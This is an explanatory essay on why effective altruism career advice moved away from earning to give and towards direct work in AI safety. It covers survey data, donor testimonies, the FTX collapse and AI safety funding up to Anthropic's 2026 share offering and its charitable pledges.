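# The Declining Status of Earning to Give Next to Direct AI Safety Work

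## What is earning to give, and why did career advisers turn away from it?

Earning to give means choosing a higher-paid job in order to donate a large share of the income. It was one of the first ideas that made effective altruism (EA) known, a movement that tries to find the ways of helping others that do the most good and act on them. The usual alternative is direct work, which means doing good through the job itself, such as by running a charity or researching a disease. Over the past decade, EA career advisers have come to favour direct work, above all in AI safety, the field that tries to keep advanced AI systems from causing disasters. Many people who earn to give say they lost standing in the community during that time.

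Earning to give is one of the ideas that 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation, says it is best known for. Its current page, *Earning to give*, sets three conditions. First, the job must pay more than the person would otherwise earn, and the person must believe the work is harmless or beneficial. Second, the donations must be large, typically 20–50% of total salary. Third, they must go to organisations the donor thinks are highly effective. A surgeon who would have been a surgeon anyway and gives 5% of her pay to her old university is therefore not earning to give.

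### The original argument

The idea of earning to give is older than its name. In 1996 the philosopher Peter Unger wrote that a law professor could leave her post for a corporate firm and give most of her new income to save distant children. He argued that for many academics it was seriously wrong not to do something similar. Jeff Kaufman's *History of "Earning to Give"* (2012) collects this and other early versions of the idea. Kaufman, a software engineer, thought the existing term "professional philanthropy" was misleading and asked around for a better one. Brian Tomasik, who writes about reducing suffering, suggested "earning to give".

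Tomasik had made the case for earning to give at length in a 2006 essay, *Why activists should consider making lots of money*, which he went on revising for years. In his example, Alice and ten other people apply to coordinate a campaign. Alice gets the job and feels good about her work, but she forgets that one of the ten would have done much of it in her place. This is called replaceability, the degree to which someone else would do a job about as well if you did not take it. If Alice instead took a well-paid job and donated, whoever would otherwise have held that job would probably have given little away, so nearly all of her giving would be extra.

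William MacAskill, an Oxford philosopher and co-founder of 80,000 Hours, illustrated the argument with numbers in *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference* (2013, in print 2014). In his example, a graduate named Sophie can work for a charity on $50,000 a year, or earn $150,000 elsewhere and donate two thirds of it. If she donates, she still lives on $50,000, and her gifts pay for two charity workers, one to replace her and one more. She can also give to the best charity she knows of, whereas she can only work where someone will hire her, and she can redirect her donations in twenty years if she changes her mind about what matters most. MacAskill also considers replaceability, the fact that someone else would take the charity job if Sophie didn't. If she would save ten lives a week there and the runner-up would save nine, her taking the job saves one extra life a week.

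MacAskill multiplies these considerations together. Sophie's donations would pay for two workers at a charity ten times as cost-effective as the one that would have employed her, and half of her own direct work would have happened anyway, so he estimates that donating would make 2 × 10 ÷ 0.5 = 40 times the difference. He calls these figures conservative, but they depend on assumptions that may not hold. The factor of ten applies only if Sophie would donate to a much better charity than the one she would work for. For a graduate with a job offer from the charity she would otherwise fund, that factor is one, and the total drops to 4. If nobody else could do the job, it drops to 2. Even a total of 2 requires that $100,000 be enough to hire two people as good as Sophie, which is true only where such people are available and only the money to pay them is missing.

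In a February 2013 article for the business magazine Quartz, *To save the world, don't get a job at a charity*, MacAskill described the charitable sector as "people-rich but money-poor". Benjamin Todd, another co-founder of 80,000 Hours, recalls in an interview about what the community most needs that around 2012 the young movement had plenty of interested people and hardly any money. Staff at 80,000 Hours started on about £15,000 a year. The current version of Tomasik's essay makes an exception for fringe causes and new charities, where it can be hard to hire anyone but yourself. AI safety would soon become the leading example of this exception.

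### Short of money or short of people

Two terms came to dominate the discussion. An organisation or field is funding-constrained if it would gain more from extra money than from extra good applicants, and talent-constrained if it would gain more from extra people with the right skills. A charity that hands out mosquito nets at $5 each, with two staff who could manage any number of them, would be funding-constrained. Another $50,000 would buy 10,000 nets, while spending it on another manager would add none. A research institute with money for five posts at $100,000 each, but only three people able to fill them, would be talent-constrained. Another $100,000 would go unspent, while a fourth researcher would raise its output by perhaps a third.

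An employer can always spend money to get more staff, by raising salaries or paying to train newcomers, but this is slow and expensive in a talent-constrained field.

### The turn of 2015

On 6 July 2015 MacAskill tried to correct the impression that 80,000 Hours mainly promoted earning to give. He had asked the team what portion of altruistic graduates from a good university, open to any career, should aim to earn to give for the long term. The four answers were 10%, 15%, 15% and 20%, so the median was 15%. MacAskill called this a straw poll, and four colleagues are too small a sample to show much, but he also gave substantive reasons. EA organisations were reporting more trouble finding people than money. Some donors could already cover several salaries each. Good Ventures, the foundation of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, meant to spend most of its billions over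 the next 30 to 40 years, and people would be needed to spend that money well. He also regretted having led with earning to give in the early marketing, because people remembered it and not the rest of the advice.

The same month, 80,000 Hours withdrew much of its support for the replaceability argument. In *'Replaceability' isn't as important as you might think (or we've suggested)* (2015), it pointed out that employers often fail to fill a skilled post at all, or find the second choice much worse than the first, and that a displaced runner-up does good elsewhere. The organisation apologised for having perhaps scared people away from valuable jobs, "ironically, including at 80,000 Hours". It still recommended earning to give to people who were unusually good at making money, and still valued the flexibility of donations.

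Peter Wildeford, then writing as Peter Hurford, thought the 15% far too low. In *Peter Hurford thinks that a large proportion of people should earn to give* (2015), he proposed 50%, or even 80%, for the movement as a whole. He estimated how much room for donations each direct worker creates. The Against Malaria Foundation (AMF) had two full-time staff and could use about $5 million more, or $2.5 million per employee. One survey found that people earning to give donated an average of $9,500 a year, so it would take 263 of them to match one AMF employee, which implies that 99.6% of people should earn to give. At the other extreme, he used GiveDirectly, which sends cash to poor households, with $40,000 of room per employee and donors giving a hoped-for $56,000 a year. That makes one donor for every 1.4 workers. Wildeford gave the donors' share as 29%, but it is about 42% (one in 2.4), so even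 his low estimate supports earning to give more strongly than he claimed.

He also made a simpler calculation for organisations that spend most of their budgets on salaries. If a worker costs $50,000 a year and only 15% of people earn to give, each donor has to support between five and six workers. That requires about $283,000 a year from each donor (he put it at over $330,000), and few gave close to that much.

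Todd replied in the comments that Wildeford had chosen the two charities best able to absorb money, so it was unsurprising that they could absorb so much. He added that Wildeford had compared AMF's exceptional founder with an average donor. A donor of equal talent might give millions, which would bring the ratio down to something like one to one. Another commenter noted that many people would go into government, academia or foundations, where they neither give much nor need EA salaries, and that alone lowers the share of donors. These points don't justify the 15% figure, but they do show that the answer depended on which causes one had in mind. MacAskill had already said that anyone who thought cash transfers to the very poor were among the best options should want a higher share.

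Todd made the general case that November in *Why you should focus more on talent gaps, not funding gaps* (2015). He argued that the movement began by asking where to donate, so it found causes that needed donations and overlooked foreign policy, scientific research and other work that money alone cannot buy. He expected the imbalance to grow. Coefficient Giving, the large grantmaker then called Open Philanthropy and funded mainly by Good Ventures, was granting some tens of millions of dollars a year and would need to grant more than $400 million a year to spend down an $8 billion fortune. He expected no comparable increase in the number of people able to use the money. He allowed for exceptions, chiefly cash transfers and the campaign against factory farming, which had keen volunteers but too little money to hire them.

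AI safety fitted the new advice unusually well. Elon Musk had just given $10 million for research through the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks, and Coefficient Giving had added about $1 million, which it judged enough to fund the remaining good proposals. Two university centres had raised large grants but might not fill their posts. Todd knew of other funders, including billionaires, who would pay for safety researchers if they could find them. Higher salaries would not help much, because few people wanted to learn the skills, which took years to acquire. Donors also could not simply hire ordinary computer scientists, because the research questions were vague and progress was hard to judge from day to day, so a researcher who did not care about the problem could drift for a long time before anybody noticed.

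That account rests largely on Todd's private conversations, and a former recruiter for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety group, had already disputed the framing in a comment on Wildeford's post. The recruiter argued that if MIRI can't find a world-class researcher for $50,000 a year, it is unclear whether it lacks talent or money. With reliable funding, MIRI could ease the shortage of people by running seminars at Stanford and Berkeley, bringing in visiting professors and paying researchers to recruit. But the recruiter granted that mathematicians were harder to find than donations at the time.

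By 2016 MacAskill was worried that people would turn too far away from earning to give. He agreed that the money already raised made further donations less valuable, but 15% still seemed to him about the right share of people to earn to give. A donor may disagree with the big funders about what deserves support, or may come to disagree later. Large funders also overlook small gaps, and some cap their share of a group's budget, so a donation from someone else lets them give more. He also wanted the right people to keep earning, which depends on what each would give up. Suppose Jane could either donate $100,000 a year or write eight research papers, while Joe could donate $50,000 or write three papers just as good. Jane is better at both, but she would give up eight papers for every $100,000 donated and Joe would give up only six, so Joe should earn and Jane should do research. MacAskill thought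 that for someone worried about AI who could join a lab's safety team, the research job might well be better than even a very good one in quantitative trading.

### Asking the organisations

The most detailed evidence for the new advice came from surveys of employers. In 80,000 Hours' *What are the most important talent gaps in the effective altruism community* (2017), leaders at 17 organisations rated how much shortages of talent and funding held them back, from 0 to 4. Talent scored 2.5 and funding 1.2. They also thought that doubling their funding over three years would let them do 28% more good, while doubling the pool of good applicants would let them do 49% more. The median respondent would have wanted $250,000 to go without a recent junior hire for three years and $1 million to go without a senior one, far more than a typical person earning to give could donate.

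There are good reasons to discount those dollar figures. 80,000 Hours suspected that many of the 38 respondents had answered without much thought, and noticed that many had answered one of the harder questions backwards. The sample consisted mostly of groups founded by committed effective altruists and did not include AMF, the charity behind Wildeford's most striking number. It covered the employers that 80,000 Hours readers were likely to apply to, and is weak evidence about charities in general. Still, talent ranked above funding again the next year. The *2018 talent gaps survey* found little change, with scores of 2.8 for talent and 1.5 for funding, according to a summary published by Giving Compass, a site for donors.

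Readers took "talent-constrained" to mean that any able person who applied would get a job. In late 2018, 80,000 Hours conceded that this was partly its own fault and published a correction, *Think twice before talking about talent gaps*. It explained that fields lack particular skills but rarely lack applicants. AI safety needed machine-learning researchers who could start new lines of research and who understood the alignment problem (how to get AI systems to pursue the goals people intend). It also needed policy experts suited to influential government posts, and people who could run a small non-profit. Shortages were worse for more specialized roles, but any given applicant was also less likely to be able to fill them. Employers typically accept 1–10% of applicants in a hiring round, so even one that accepted three times its usual share would reject most of them. An employer might also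 pay a great deal to keep a colleague without wanting ten more, since recruiting and training take time that small teams lack.

80,000 Hours still rarely considered earning to give the best choice for people who could fill the scarce roles, but continued to recommend it to people whose skills did not match those roles. This second group was bound to be the majority.

### The funding overhang

Then the money grew again. In mid-2021 Todd published a rough count for 80,000 Hours: about $46 billion committed to EA causes, against some 7,400 active members of the community. That is around $6 million a head. The community was giving away only about 1% of the total each year. Todd called the result a funding overhang, meaning money committed to a cause faster than people and projects appear that can use it well, and illustrated it with round, partly invented numbers:

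| | 2015 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Committed money | $10 billion | $50 billion |
| People | 2,500 | 7,500 |
| Yearly cost of employing 30% of them at $100,000 each | $75 million | $225 million |
| Yearly income from the money at 2% | $200 million | $1,000 million |
| Overhang per year | $125 million | $775 million |

In this example, the number of people triples and the overhang still grows sixfold. But the calculation counts only salaries, and a field that learns to spend on outside academics or computing power can absorb much more money. Todd thought the overhang was mainly in community-building and in work on the long-term future, which includes AI safety, and was much less sure there was one in global health. He also warned that the fortunes were volatile, especially the stake in the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, which collapsed the following year.

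He would typically rather find one more good grantmaker or project leader than a donor giving $3 million a year, and often rather than one giving $10 million. Based on his estimate, he advised young people to look hard at other options before earning to give, and people already doing it to ask whether they could switch. He still saw a role for medium-sized donors, who can fund small projects that a large grantmaker has no time to examine.

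### The advice now

AI has since become central to 80,000 Hours' work. The organisation's *Half-year update* for late 2025 says the new edition of its career guide treats AI as the most pressing issue facing society. When Qureshi (2026) interviewed Todd about the book for the organisation's podcast, they discussed donating as one way to help without changing careers. Todd's example was METR, a group that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, which had about 30 promising projects but only enough staff to start one or two a quarter.

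80,000 Hours now says on its earning to give page that it does not think the path is "typically the best way to make an impact", but that many people should at least consider it. The path suits people who fit a high-earning job well, are building skills there for later, are very unsure which problems matter most, or care about a field that is short of money. Anyone deciding between earning to give and direct work can ask an organisation they admire whether it would rather have their work or, say, $30,000 a year. Kaufman, who was once the page's model case with a $250,000 salary at Google, left the company in 2022 to work on detecting pandemics early. He and his wife still donate, but they now expect to do most of their good through their jobs.

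## Did earning to give lose status, and was AI safety the reason?

An adviser can rank a career lower without anyone thinking less of the people in it. When donors say that earning to give lost status, they may mean any of four things, and the evidence is different for each: fewer people do it, people praise it less in public, other members treat donors worse in person, or EA organisations spend less time on donors.

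### How many people earn to give

The available figures come from different groups of people, who answered different questions:

| Year | Who answered | What they chose | Earning to give |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | Survey respondents who named a career | The career they were aiming for | 34.1% |
| 2016 | Attendees of EA Global, the main EA conference | Their long-term plan for impact | 10% |
| 2019 | 1,877 survey respondents | Every path they planned to follow | 37.8% |
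| 2022 | 3,270 survey respondents | One main career strategy | 10.2% |
| 2024 | At most 2,078 survey respondents | One main career strategy | 15% |

The wording of the survey questions could explain most of the apparent collapse in earning to give after 2014, its recovery by 2019 and its second collapse. In the 2019 EA Survey, respondents could tick as many careers as they liked. Earning to give came first, just ahead of working at an EA organisation, and 219 people ticked both. Only 283 people, 15% of those who answered, ticked earning to give alone.

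The 2016 figure that MacAskill reported covers about a thousand people at a conference. *Review of EA Global 2016* (Labenz, 2016) gives creating connections as the conference's first goal. Someone who donates from an ordinary job has less reason to attend than someone looking for work or staff. The 10% of attendees in 2016 and the 15% of survey respondents in 2024 therefore do not show growth.

Only the last two rows are comparable. A commenter on the EA Forum, the community's main discussion site, remarked that earning to give was the second most common route in the 2022 survey, excluding people who were still deciding. *EA Survey 2022*, by Sleegers and Moss, confirms this, but also shows that research was twice as common, at 20.6%. In 2024 the share earning to give rose by almost half, but the number fell from 335 to at most 312 because far fewer people answered the survey. Fewer respondents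 were undecided in 2024, which raises every other share. With undecided respondents excluded, earning to give still rose from about 12.7% to 17.4%, so the path was probably becoming more popular by then. Neither survey shows what happened before 2022, when most of the complaints began.

The surveys also show that earning to give is less common among highly engaged respondents. It was the main strategy of 5.7% of them in 2022 and 9.8% in 2024, compared with 15.7% and 21.4% of less engaged respondents. The people at the centre of the community, who do most to set its tone, seldom earn to give. But part of the gap comes from the scale on which respondents rated their own engagement. It gave working at an EA organisation as an example of the highest level, so a donor who gave away half their salary might still have chosen a lower one.

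### How much they donate

Many people who say they earn to give donate rather little. David Moss, who works on the survey, gave figures from its 2020 edition in *Debate: Are enough EAs earning to give?*, an EA Forum discussion from July 2025. The median person earning to give donated 4.58% of their income, and the median amount was $2,000. About 30% gave at least a tenth of their income, while 38% gave less than $1,000. Most people earning to give thus fall far short of the 20–50% in 80,000 Hours' definition. Their median share was still about twice the median for all respondents, which was 2.14% according to *Donations*, a report by Rethink Priorities, the research group that runs the survey.

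Moss attributes this to many of them being new. Those who had joined between 2009 and 2014 gave a median of around 20% of their income and $20,000. Newer members may reach that level as their pay rises. But the less generous early members may also have left by 2020, in which case the newcomers will never catch up as a group.

The survey has not included a donation question since. The best newer figures are in *Thoughts on earning to give (MCF 2024 memo)*, which a staff member of Giving What We Can wrote for a meeting of EA leaders. Giving What We Can asks people to pledge a tenth of their income to effective charities, and about 2,400 pledgers reported their income for 2023. Of these, 243 gave more than 20% of it and 121 gave more than half. Some of these large donors will have had ordinary jobs or done direct work, and other large donors never report to the organisation, so the memo puts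 the number of people earning to give only at "at least 100s".

These figures are also relevant to status. A community that admires sacrifice might think highly of someone who earns to give and donates half their income, but much less of someone who donates 4%, whatever it believes about AI.

### Praise online, coolness offline

The earliest clear complaint came from Wildeford, who had argued in 2015 that at least half the movement should earn to give. In 2018 he wrote that the path had gone from high-status to "depressing and low-status". He found this strange when so many members could not get jobs at EA organisations, and he would not have been surprised if earning to give were the best option for more than half of EA Survey respondents. 80,000 Hours replied that the path could be a great option and that it did not intend to demoralise anyone, but it still thought that people who might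 suit its priority careers should try those first.

Wildeford returned to the subject in 2019, in a comment on a post by someone who had spent a year applying for EA jobs without success. He complained that the community was making earning to give "uncool", and sketched a conversation that he admitted he had dramatised. Bob offers to donate $10,000 a year, enough to save four or five lives. Alice tells him that it isn't much and that he should do direct work. When Bob suggests research on preventing pandemics, she says he would probably mess it up.

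Another commenter, who had earned to give full-time, had the opposite experience. Everyone he could remember meeting in EA found it very cool, and people usually congratulated those who planned to do it, though he knew that some had received worse responses. A third commenter thought both accounts could be right, because members who joined when donating was central to EA still admired earning to give, while newcomers hardly saw it mentioned on the Forum.

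Chana Messinger, another active member, described in 2023 how the new advice could hurt people who had followed the old. They had chosen jobs and made long-term plans, then lost "status and attention" partway through. Those who had taken the advice most seriously were by then established in other professions, where they might hear of the change late and find it hard to reconnect. She called the idea half-baked and said that she knew few such people. Others replied that the same thing had happened to people in global health, and to those urged into full-time community-building in 2021 and 2022, advice that also lost favour. On this view, donors suffered because EA changes its priorities quickly, and the same could happen to any group with long training or settled careers.

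The fullest account comes from Alexander Gordon-Brown, a trader in London. By 2023 he and his wife had donated £1.5 million over about ten years, or 46% of their combined gross income. He liked his work and did not regard it as a sacrifice. He wanted the company of people who took giving seriously, which he found only in the community, and he doubted that he would have given nearly as much without it. But members came to treat earning to give as "increasingly more weird, especially offline". Around 2021 he was tempted to conclude that if they thought his money worthless, he might as well keep it, and he partly gave in. He needed some distance from the community to stay motivated. He had also begun to save more, partly because leaders kept stressing the shortage of talent and he would need a cushion before taking a large pay cut. His old friends were still in the movement, so he thought the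 change was worse for people who joined later.

His post became one of the most upvoted in the Forum's history. The votes are good evidence that members admire a very large donor who writes well, but they are little evidence about his complaint, which was mainly about how people behave offline. In 2024 he said that people were mostly nice about his choices, especially online, and that EA's defenders pointed to donations like his when outsiders attacked it. Yet some of those defenders, he said, had spent years trying to get him to stop earning to give, or at least to stop donating to the charities recommended by GiveWell, a charity evaluator focused on global health. He said he gained nothing from public praise by people who privately thought his choices were foolish, and would rather they said nothing.

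These accounts show that some donors felt less respected, that the feeling dates from 2018 at the latest, and that it could reduce what a large donor gave. They don't show how common the feeling was. People with a grievance have more reason to write about it, but those who felt worst may have left without writing anything, so the accounts could overstate or understate the problem. There are also fewer independent witnesses than there seem to be, because Wildeford made both the 2018 complaint and the most quoted one from 2019, and he had favoured earning to give all along. The most useful witness may be a commenter with no stake in the matter, who joined around 2019 and never considered earning to give, but still noticed a turn against it that felt negative rather than like a neutral change of advice.

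### Where organisations spend their attention

In December 2024, Giving What We Can started a club for people earning to give, to find out who they were and what they needed. One person earning to give commented that, because they worked outside EA, it took a concerted effort to stay close to people who shared their values. Others suggested an annual retreat or pooling their donations. Giving What We Can closed the club on 22 April 2025. It still believed in the idea but was dropping several projects to focus on a new strategy.

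A month earlier, 80,000 Hours had made a larger change. Bowerman (2025), in *80,000 Hours is shifting its strategic approach to focus more on AGI*, announced that the organisation would put its proactive effort into helping people work on the transition to artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people at most intellectual tasks. 80,000 Hours thought that leading companies might plausibly build such systems by 2030, and that few people were working on the risks. Its older material would stay online. The decision shows how far the best-known source of EA career advice had moved towards one cause and direct work on it. But the decision affected every other subject as well as earning to give, and it came seven years after Wildeford's complaint, so it cannot have started the decline.

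The Centre for Effective Altruism did not narrow its focus to AI in the same way. Even so, the 2025 achievements it lists in *Building sustainable momentum* include its largest EA Global conference yet and a four-day online course for people who want to move into a high-impact career.

Donors still get some attention. The EA Forum's topic page lists five new items on earning to give within about two and a half weeks in late 2024, including a question-and-answer session with Gordon-Brown. AIM, an organisation that helps people start charities, was setting up a programme for founders who want to build companies and give away the proceeds. But posts and themed weeks cost much less than staff, and permanent staff seem to spend little of their time on people who earn to give.

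### What caused the decline

In 2022, One for the World and Giving What We Can, which both recruit donors, gave several reasons why giving had faded in EA. They said that much more money was available, and that there were fewer obvious places to donate for AI and other existential risks (threats to humanity's survival). They also said that the community had become more interested in careers, that outsiders disliked earning to give, and that well-known figures such as MacAskill had begun to talk about other things.

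Bad press doesn't explain the timing well. The newspaper columnist David Brooks warned early on that a trader who gave to fight malaria would end up "more hedge fund, less malaria". But members still admired the path then, and Gordon-Brown valued the community because it protected him from that kind of drift. The 2024 memo tentatively attributes the loss of status to FTX and to overcompensation for earlier mistakes. Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of FTX, had been the most famous person earning to give, and his fall in 2022 surely made organisations warier of promoting it. But the complaints began four years before his fall, and the share of respondents earning to give was higher in 2024 than in 2022.

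The arrival of large donors fits the decline much better. *Responses and Testimonies on EA Growth* quotes Scott Alexander, a blogger who has followed the movement closely, as saying that earning to give became much less compelling when Good Ventures began giving huge sums around 2014. The piece adds that the foundation was giving about as much each year as Giving What We Can had recorded in its whole history, some $222 million. MacAskill had given the same reason in 2016, while the change was under way.

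That explains why donations seemed less useful, but not why donors felt out of place. The growth of professional networking is a more convincing explanation, since a donor may feel irrelevant at a networking event even if nobody there is rude. One commenter in the 2025 debate argued that the movement's events and recruitment exist to produce workers for large funders to support, so small donors have little reason to spend time there. Gordon-Brown found that job networking, for which he had no use, took up more and more of the community's effort. Another commenter, replying to the two donor organisations in 2022, had left the movement when it was mostly about giving and came back when it turned to careers. To this commenter, looking for the right people to fill gaps felt like a team sport, while donating felt like a group of people playing solitaire.

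Some members may also have wanted donations to get less attention. A commenter on *The value of small donations from a longtermist perspective* objected to others who seemed to want to play down how much good donations do because they feared people would "settle" for earning to give. If that view was widespread, some of the loss of status was intended.

AI safety strengthened the effect of the large donors, because they leave less for small donors to do in a field that is short of people than in global health. 80,000 Hours' 2018 answer to Wildeford fits this. It said that its advice reflected its views about which problems were most pressing, and that earning to give would be "much more attractive" for someone focused on global health or factory farming.

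AI safety also affected prestige directly. An adviser to people starting careers in AI safety wrote in 2023 that the most influential EA funders and organisations had tried for years to raise the field's standing through generous grants, mentorship and access to prominent people. Rethink Priorities' *Which cause areas do Effective Altruism community members prioritize?* (2025) reports that global health dominated the community's early surveys. When attention moved away from global health, its donors lost standing even though their donations were as useful as before. Gordon-Brown, for example, directed about half of his giving to global poverty and most of the rest to building the EA community, including close to £250,000 to 80,000 Hours.

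The advisers had reasons besides AI to favor direct work in 2015, and earning to give would probably have lost some status anyway because of large donors and the shift toward careers. AI safety most likely added to the loss by making extra donations look less useful and by drawing admiration away from causes that still badly needed the money.

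## After FTX collapsed, was AI safety short of money or of people?

A large part of the funding overhang of 2021 was Sam Bankman-Fried's shares in FTX, his cryptocurrency exchange. He had gone into finance to donate, and FTX had made him a multibillionaire. *EA and the current funding situation*, a Forum post from before the collapse, reported that he intended to give away essentially all his wealth and that early FTX employees would add considerably to the total.

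In February 2022 he and his colleagues launched the FTX Future Fund to support work on humanity's long-term prospects, including AI safety. The fund planned to spend at least $100 million that year and had committed about $160 million by September. In November customers found that FTX could not return their deposits, and on the 11th it filed for bankruptcy. The fund's staff had resigned the day before, warning that it would probably be unable to honour many of its grants. Some groups never received their money, and others were afraid to spend what they had received because the bankruptcy estate might demand it back. *What might FTX mean for effective giving and EA funding*, written within days, called the main effect "fairly unambiguous": the movement had substantially less money than a week earlier.

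That made the remaining donors more valuable. *Bringing back earning to give* assumed that funding was again a key bottleneck and discussed how the movement could produce more donors. But Bankman-Fried, the best-known person ever to earn to give, had become the most prominent argument against it. He later received a 25-year prison sentence, and Pollard (2026), in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, reports that the whole movement's reputation suffered.

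One worry was that people who go after money pick up the morals of those around them. Ben West, an entrepreneur who had sold a company and donated part of the proceeds, heard this worry when he took questions on the Forum in November 2023. He had worked for a couple of months at Alameda Research, Bankman-Fried's trading firm, before the alleged crimes. He remembered plenty of dysfunction there but nobody endorsing theft, and he thought most people in finance and technology were fairly average people who liked maths or programming. This is one former employee's memory of a short stay, but the EA Survey figures for 2022 and 2024 do not suggest that the scandal drove many people away from earning to give.

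### Short of money, 2023 to 2024

In July 2023 John Wentworth, an alignment researcher living on a grant, reported in *Alignment Grantmaking is Funding-Limited Right Now* that grantmakers had begun to say they lacked money. For years they had told him they lacked good people and projects to fund, but that had changed within about a month. One grant round had drawn far more promising applications than it could fund, and the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), which mostly makes small grants to individuals, could not afford all the grants it wanted to make. Wentworth said his information was mostly word of mouth. He thought earning to give might become useful for alignment again, but warned that anyone who committed to it was betting that the shortage would last.

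A commenter on the post traced the shortage to FTX's spending as well as its collapse. FTX had spread money widely and promised more, so people started projects and others moved into the field, and they still needed funding when FTX failed. Another Forum user later recalled that many people had quit earning-to-give jobs to start AI safety organisations a few months before the money disappeared.

Not everyone agreed that money was the limit. Staff of Coefficient Giving had told one reader that they had too few qualified grantmakers to hand money out fast enough. Another reader compared the two funders' AI safety grants in 2022:

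| | Coefficient Giving | LTFF |
|---|---|---|
| Total | over $70 million | about $5 million |
| Number of grants | 53 | 135 |
| Median grant | $239,000 | $19,000 |

A $10,000 grant to an unknown person can take as much work to assess as a $1 million grant to an established laboratory, so individuals and small projects could be desperate for money while organisations were comfortable. But Coefficient Giving also raised its standard for grants after FTX fell and gave the loss of money as its reason, so staff time was probably not its only problem.

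A staff member at FAR, a non-profit that does technical safety research, said they would still rather hire someone good enough than have that person earn to give and donate to FAR. But they said the comparison was "getting a lot closer", and that a person with excellent earning potential and little aptitude for safety research might well do more good as a donor.

West gave estimates by cause that November. A questioner had asked how much more valuable earning to give had become since West wrote an earlier post about founders' incomes. His answer mostly compared 2023 with the year before, when FTX still had money:

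| Cause | Value of earning to give, as a multiple of its earlier value |
|---|---|
| Building the EA community | 2–10 |
| Farmed animal welfare | 2–5 |
| Global health and wellbeing | 1.5–3 |
| AI safety | 0.5–2 |

AI safety comes last, with a range that includes the possibility that earning to give had lost half its value. West had the impression that new donors had nearly made up for the loss of FTX in AI safety, though many of them found EA community-building too strange or indirect to support. He also thought that opportunities for direct work on AI had improved. These were low-confidence guesses, but they need not contradict Wentworth, because an extra dollar can buy more than it did a year ago even as earning to give falls further behind direct work.

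The next claim, in *It looks like there are some good funding opportunities in AI safety* (Todd, 2024), had better evidence. Todd drew on his work advising the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), which mainly gives away the money of the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn. In 2021 he had valued good grantmakers above most large donors, but in December 2024 he wrote that more than half of philanthropic money for AI safety came from Good Ventures, and that Good Ventures had stopped funding several kinds of work. These included many Republican-leaning think tanks, research on whether digital minds can suffer, and the rationality community around the website LessWrong. Many think tanks outside the United States also did not want its money, because they feared seeming to serve an American organisation.

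Todd guessed that groups in these categories could reach only about a quarter of the available philanthropic money. He estimated that they had to promise 1.5 to 3 times as much good per dollar as other groups to get a grant. If he was right, a donor who funded the best of their projects that narrowly missed a grant would do up to three times as much good as one who added to the ordinary pool. SFF had planned to give away $5–15 million in its round. It gave over $19 million and still left funding gaps, though Todd expected other donors to fill the most pressing ones within a couple of years.

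### Far more money, 2025 to 2026

Other donors did arrive, and the existing ones gave much more. These are rough estimates from mid-2026 of what the main funders spend on AI safety:

| Funder | 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400 million | $1 billion |
| Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors | $60 million | $350 million |
| OpenAI Foundation | nothing | $250 million |
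| Macroscopic Ventures | $30 million | $100 million |
| SFF | $35 million | $30 million |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10 million | $20 million |

The six together would more than triple their spending in a year, from about $535 million to $1.75 billion. The total could be far off, because Longview's figure is double its spending in the first half of the year and the OpenAI Foundation's is a guess based on its early grants. But Coefficient Giving alone expects to spend about fourteen times what it spent on the field in 2022.

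Eighteen months after FAR, now called FAR.AI, appealed for funding, Todd still thought Good Ventures was probably giving too little to technical non-profits like it, partly because Coefficient Giving had struggled to hire grantmakers for that area. In January 2026 *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) announced commitments made during 2025 by Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences, SFF and others. FAR.AI planned to use the money to grow from 15 researchers to more than 30 within a year and to pay for a new team on technical governance. By then an established research group with a good record could raise money from several funders at once, though new or politically awkward groups may have found it much harder.

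### The Anthropic shares

All of this is small next to the wealth that Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, has created. Its public offering has happened. As Canelakes (2026), in *'Voluntary, revocable'*, reports, Anthropic priced its shares at $83 on 18 November 2026, raised a record $81.3 billion and began trading the next day at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion. The charitable commitments come from the company, its staff and its seven founders:

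| Commitment | Value at $83 a share | When it can be paid |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund, 5% of the company | $70 billion | No timetable yet |
| Shares pledged by staff | about $20 billion | Mostly from spring 2027 |
| Anthropic's match of staff pledges | about $46 billion | Depends on the staff pledges |
| Founders' pledge of 80% of their shares | $112 billion | Mostly from late 2027 |

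About half the staff take part in the matching programme. Anthropic adds three shares for each one pledged by longer-serving employees and one for each pledged by newer ones. The founders have promised the most, but their pledges are the least binding. Anthropic describes them in its filing as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent, and the founders have not decided when they will give, how much or to whom.

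Very little of this could be given away on the first day. According to a German market report, *Anthropic* (2026), staff could sell a tenth of their shares when trading opened. Most of the rest stays locked for up to 180 days, until mid-May 2027, or somewhat earlier if first-quarter results come out in time. The founders must wait up to a year, though they can sell a portion after about six months.

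The value may also change before then. The shares closed at $97.17 on the first day and at $87.64 two sessions later, which cut the estimated value of the company's and staff's commitments by billions. MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026) warns that the locked shares could lower the price as they reach the market over the next year. Unlike FTX, Anthropic is a listed company with audited accounts, but charities that hire based on its share price would repeat the mistake of 2022.

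By late November only small sums had reached charities. Anthropic had pledged $50 million for non-profits in the San Francisco Bay Area, and the first $500,000 went to a food bank, a shelter and two other local groups. It had also promised $200 million for work on AI's effects on jobs and $150 million for a fellowship that places people in non-profits. It had given $40 million to Public First Action, which campaigns for AI safeguards, but Canelakes counts that as policy spending, not charity.

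Staff money may take longer to reach charities than the lock-up suggests. Many donors use a donor-advised fund, an account that gives them the tax deduction at once and lets them choose the charities later, with no minimum yearly payout. West put his donations into one as soon as he sold his company, and by November 2023 he had paid out only about 20%. Not all of the staff money will go to AI safety, either. Pollard found that charities that give cash to poor households or study the welfare of wild animals were preparing for it.

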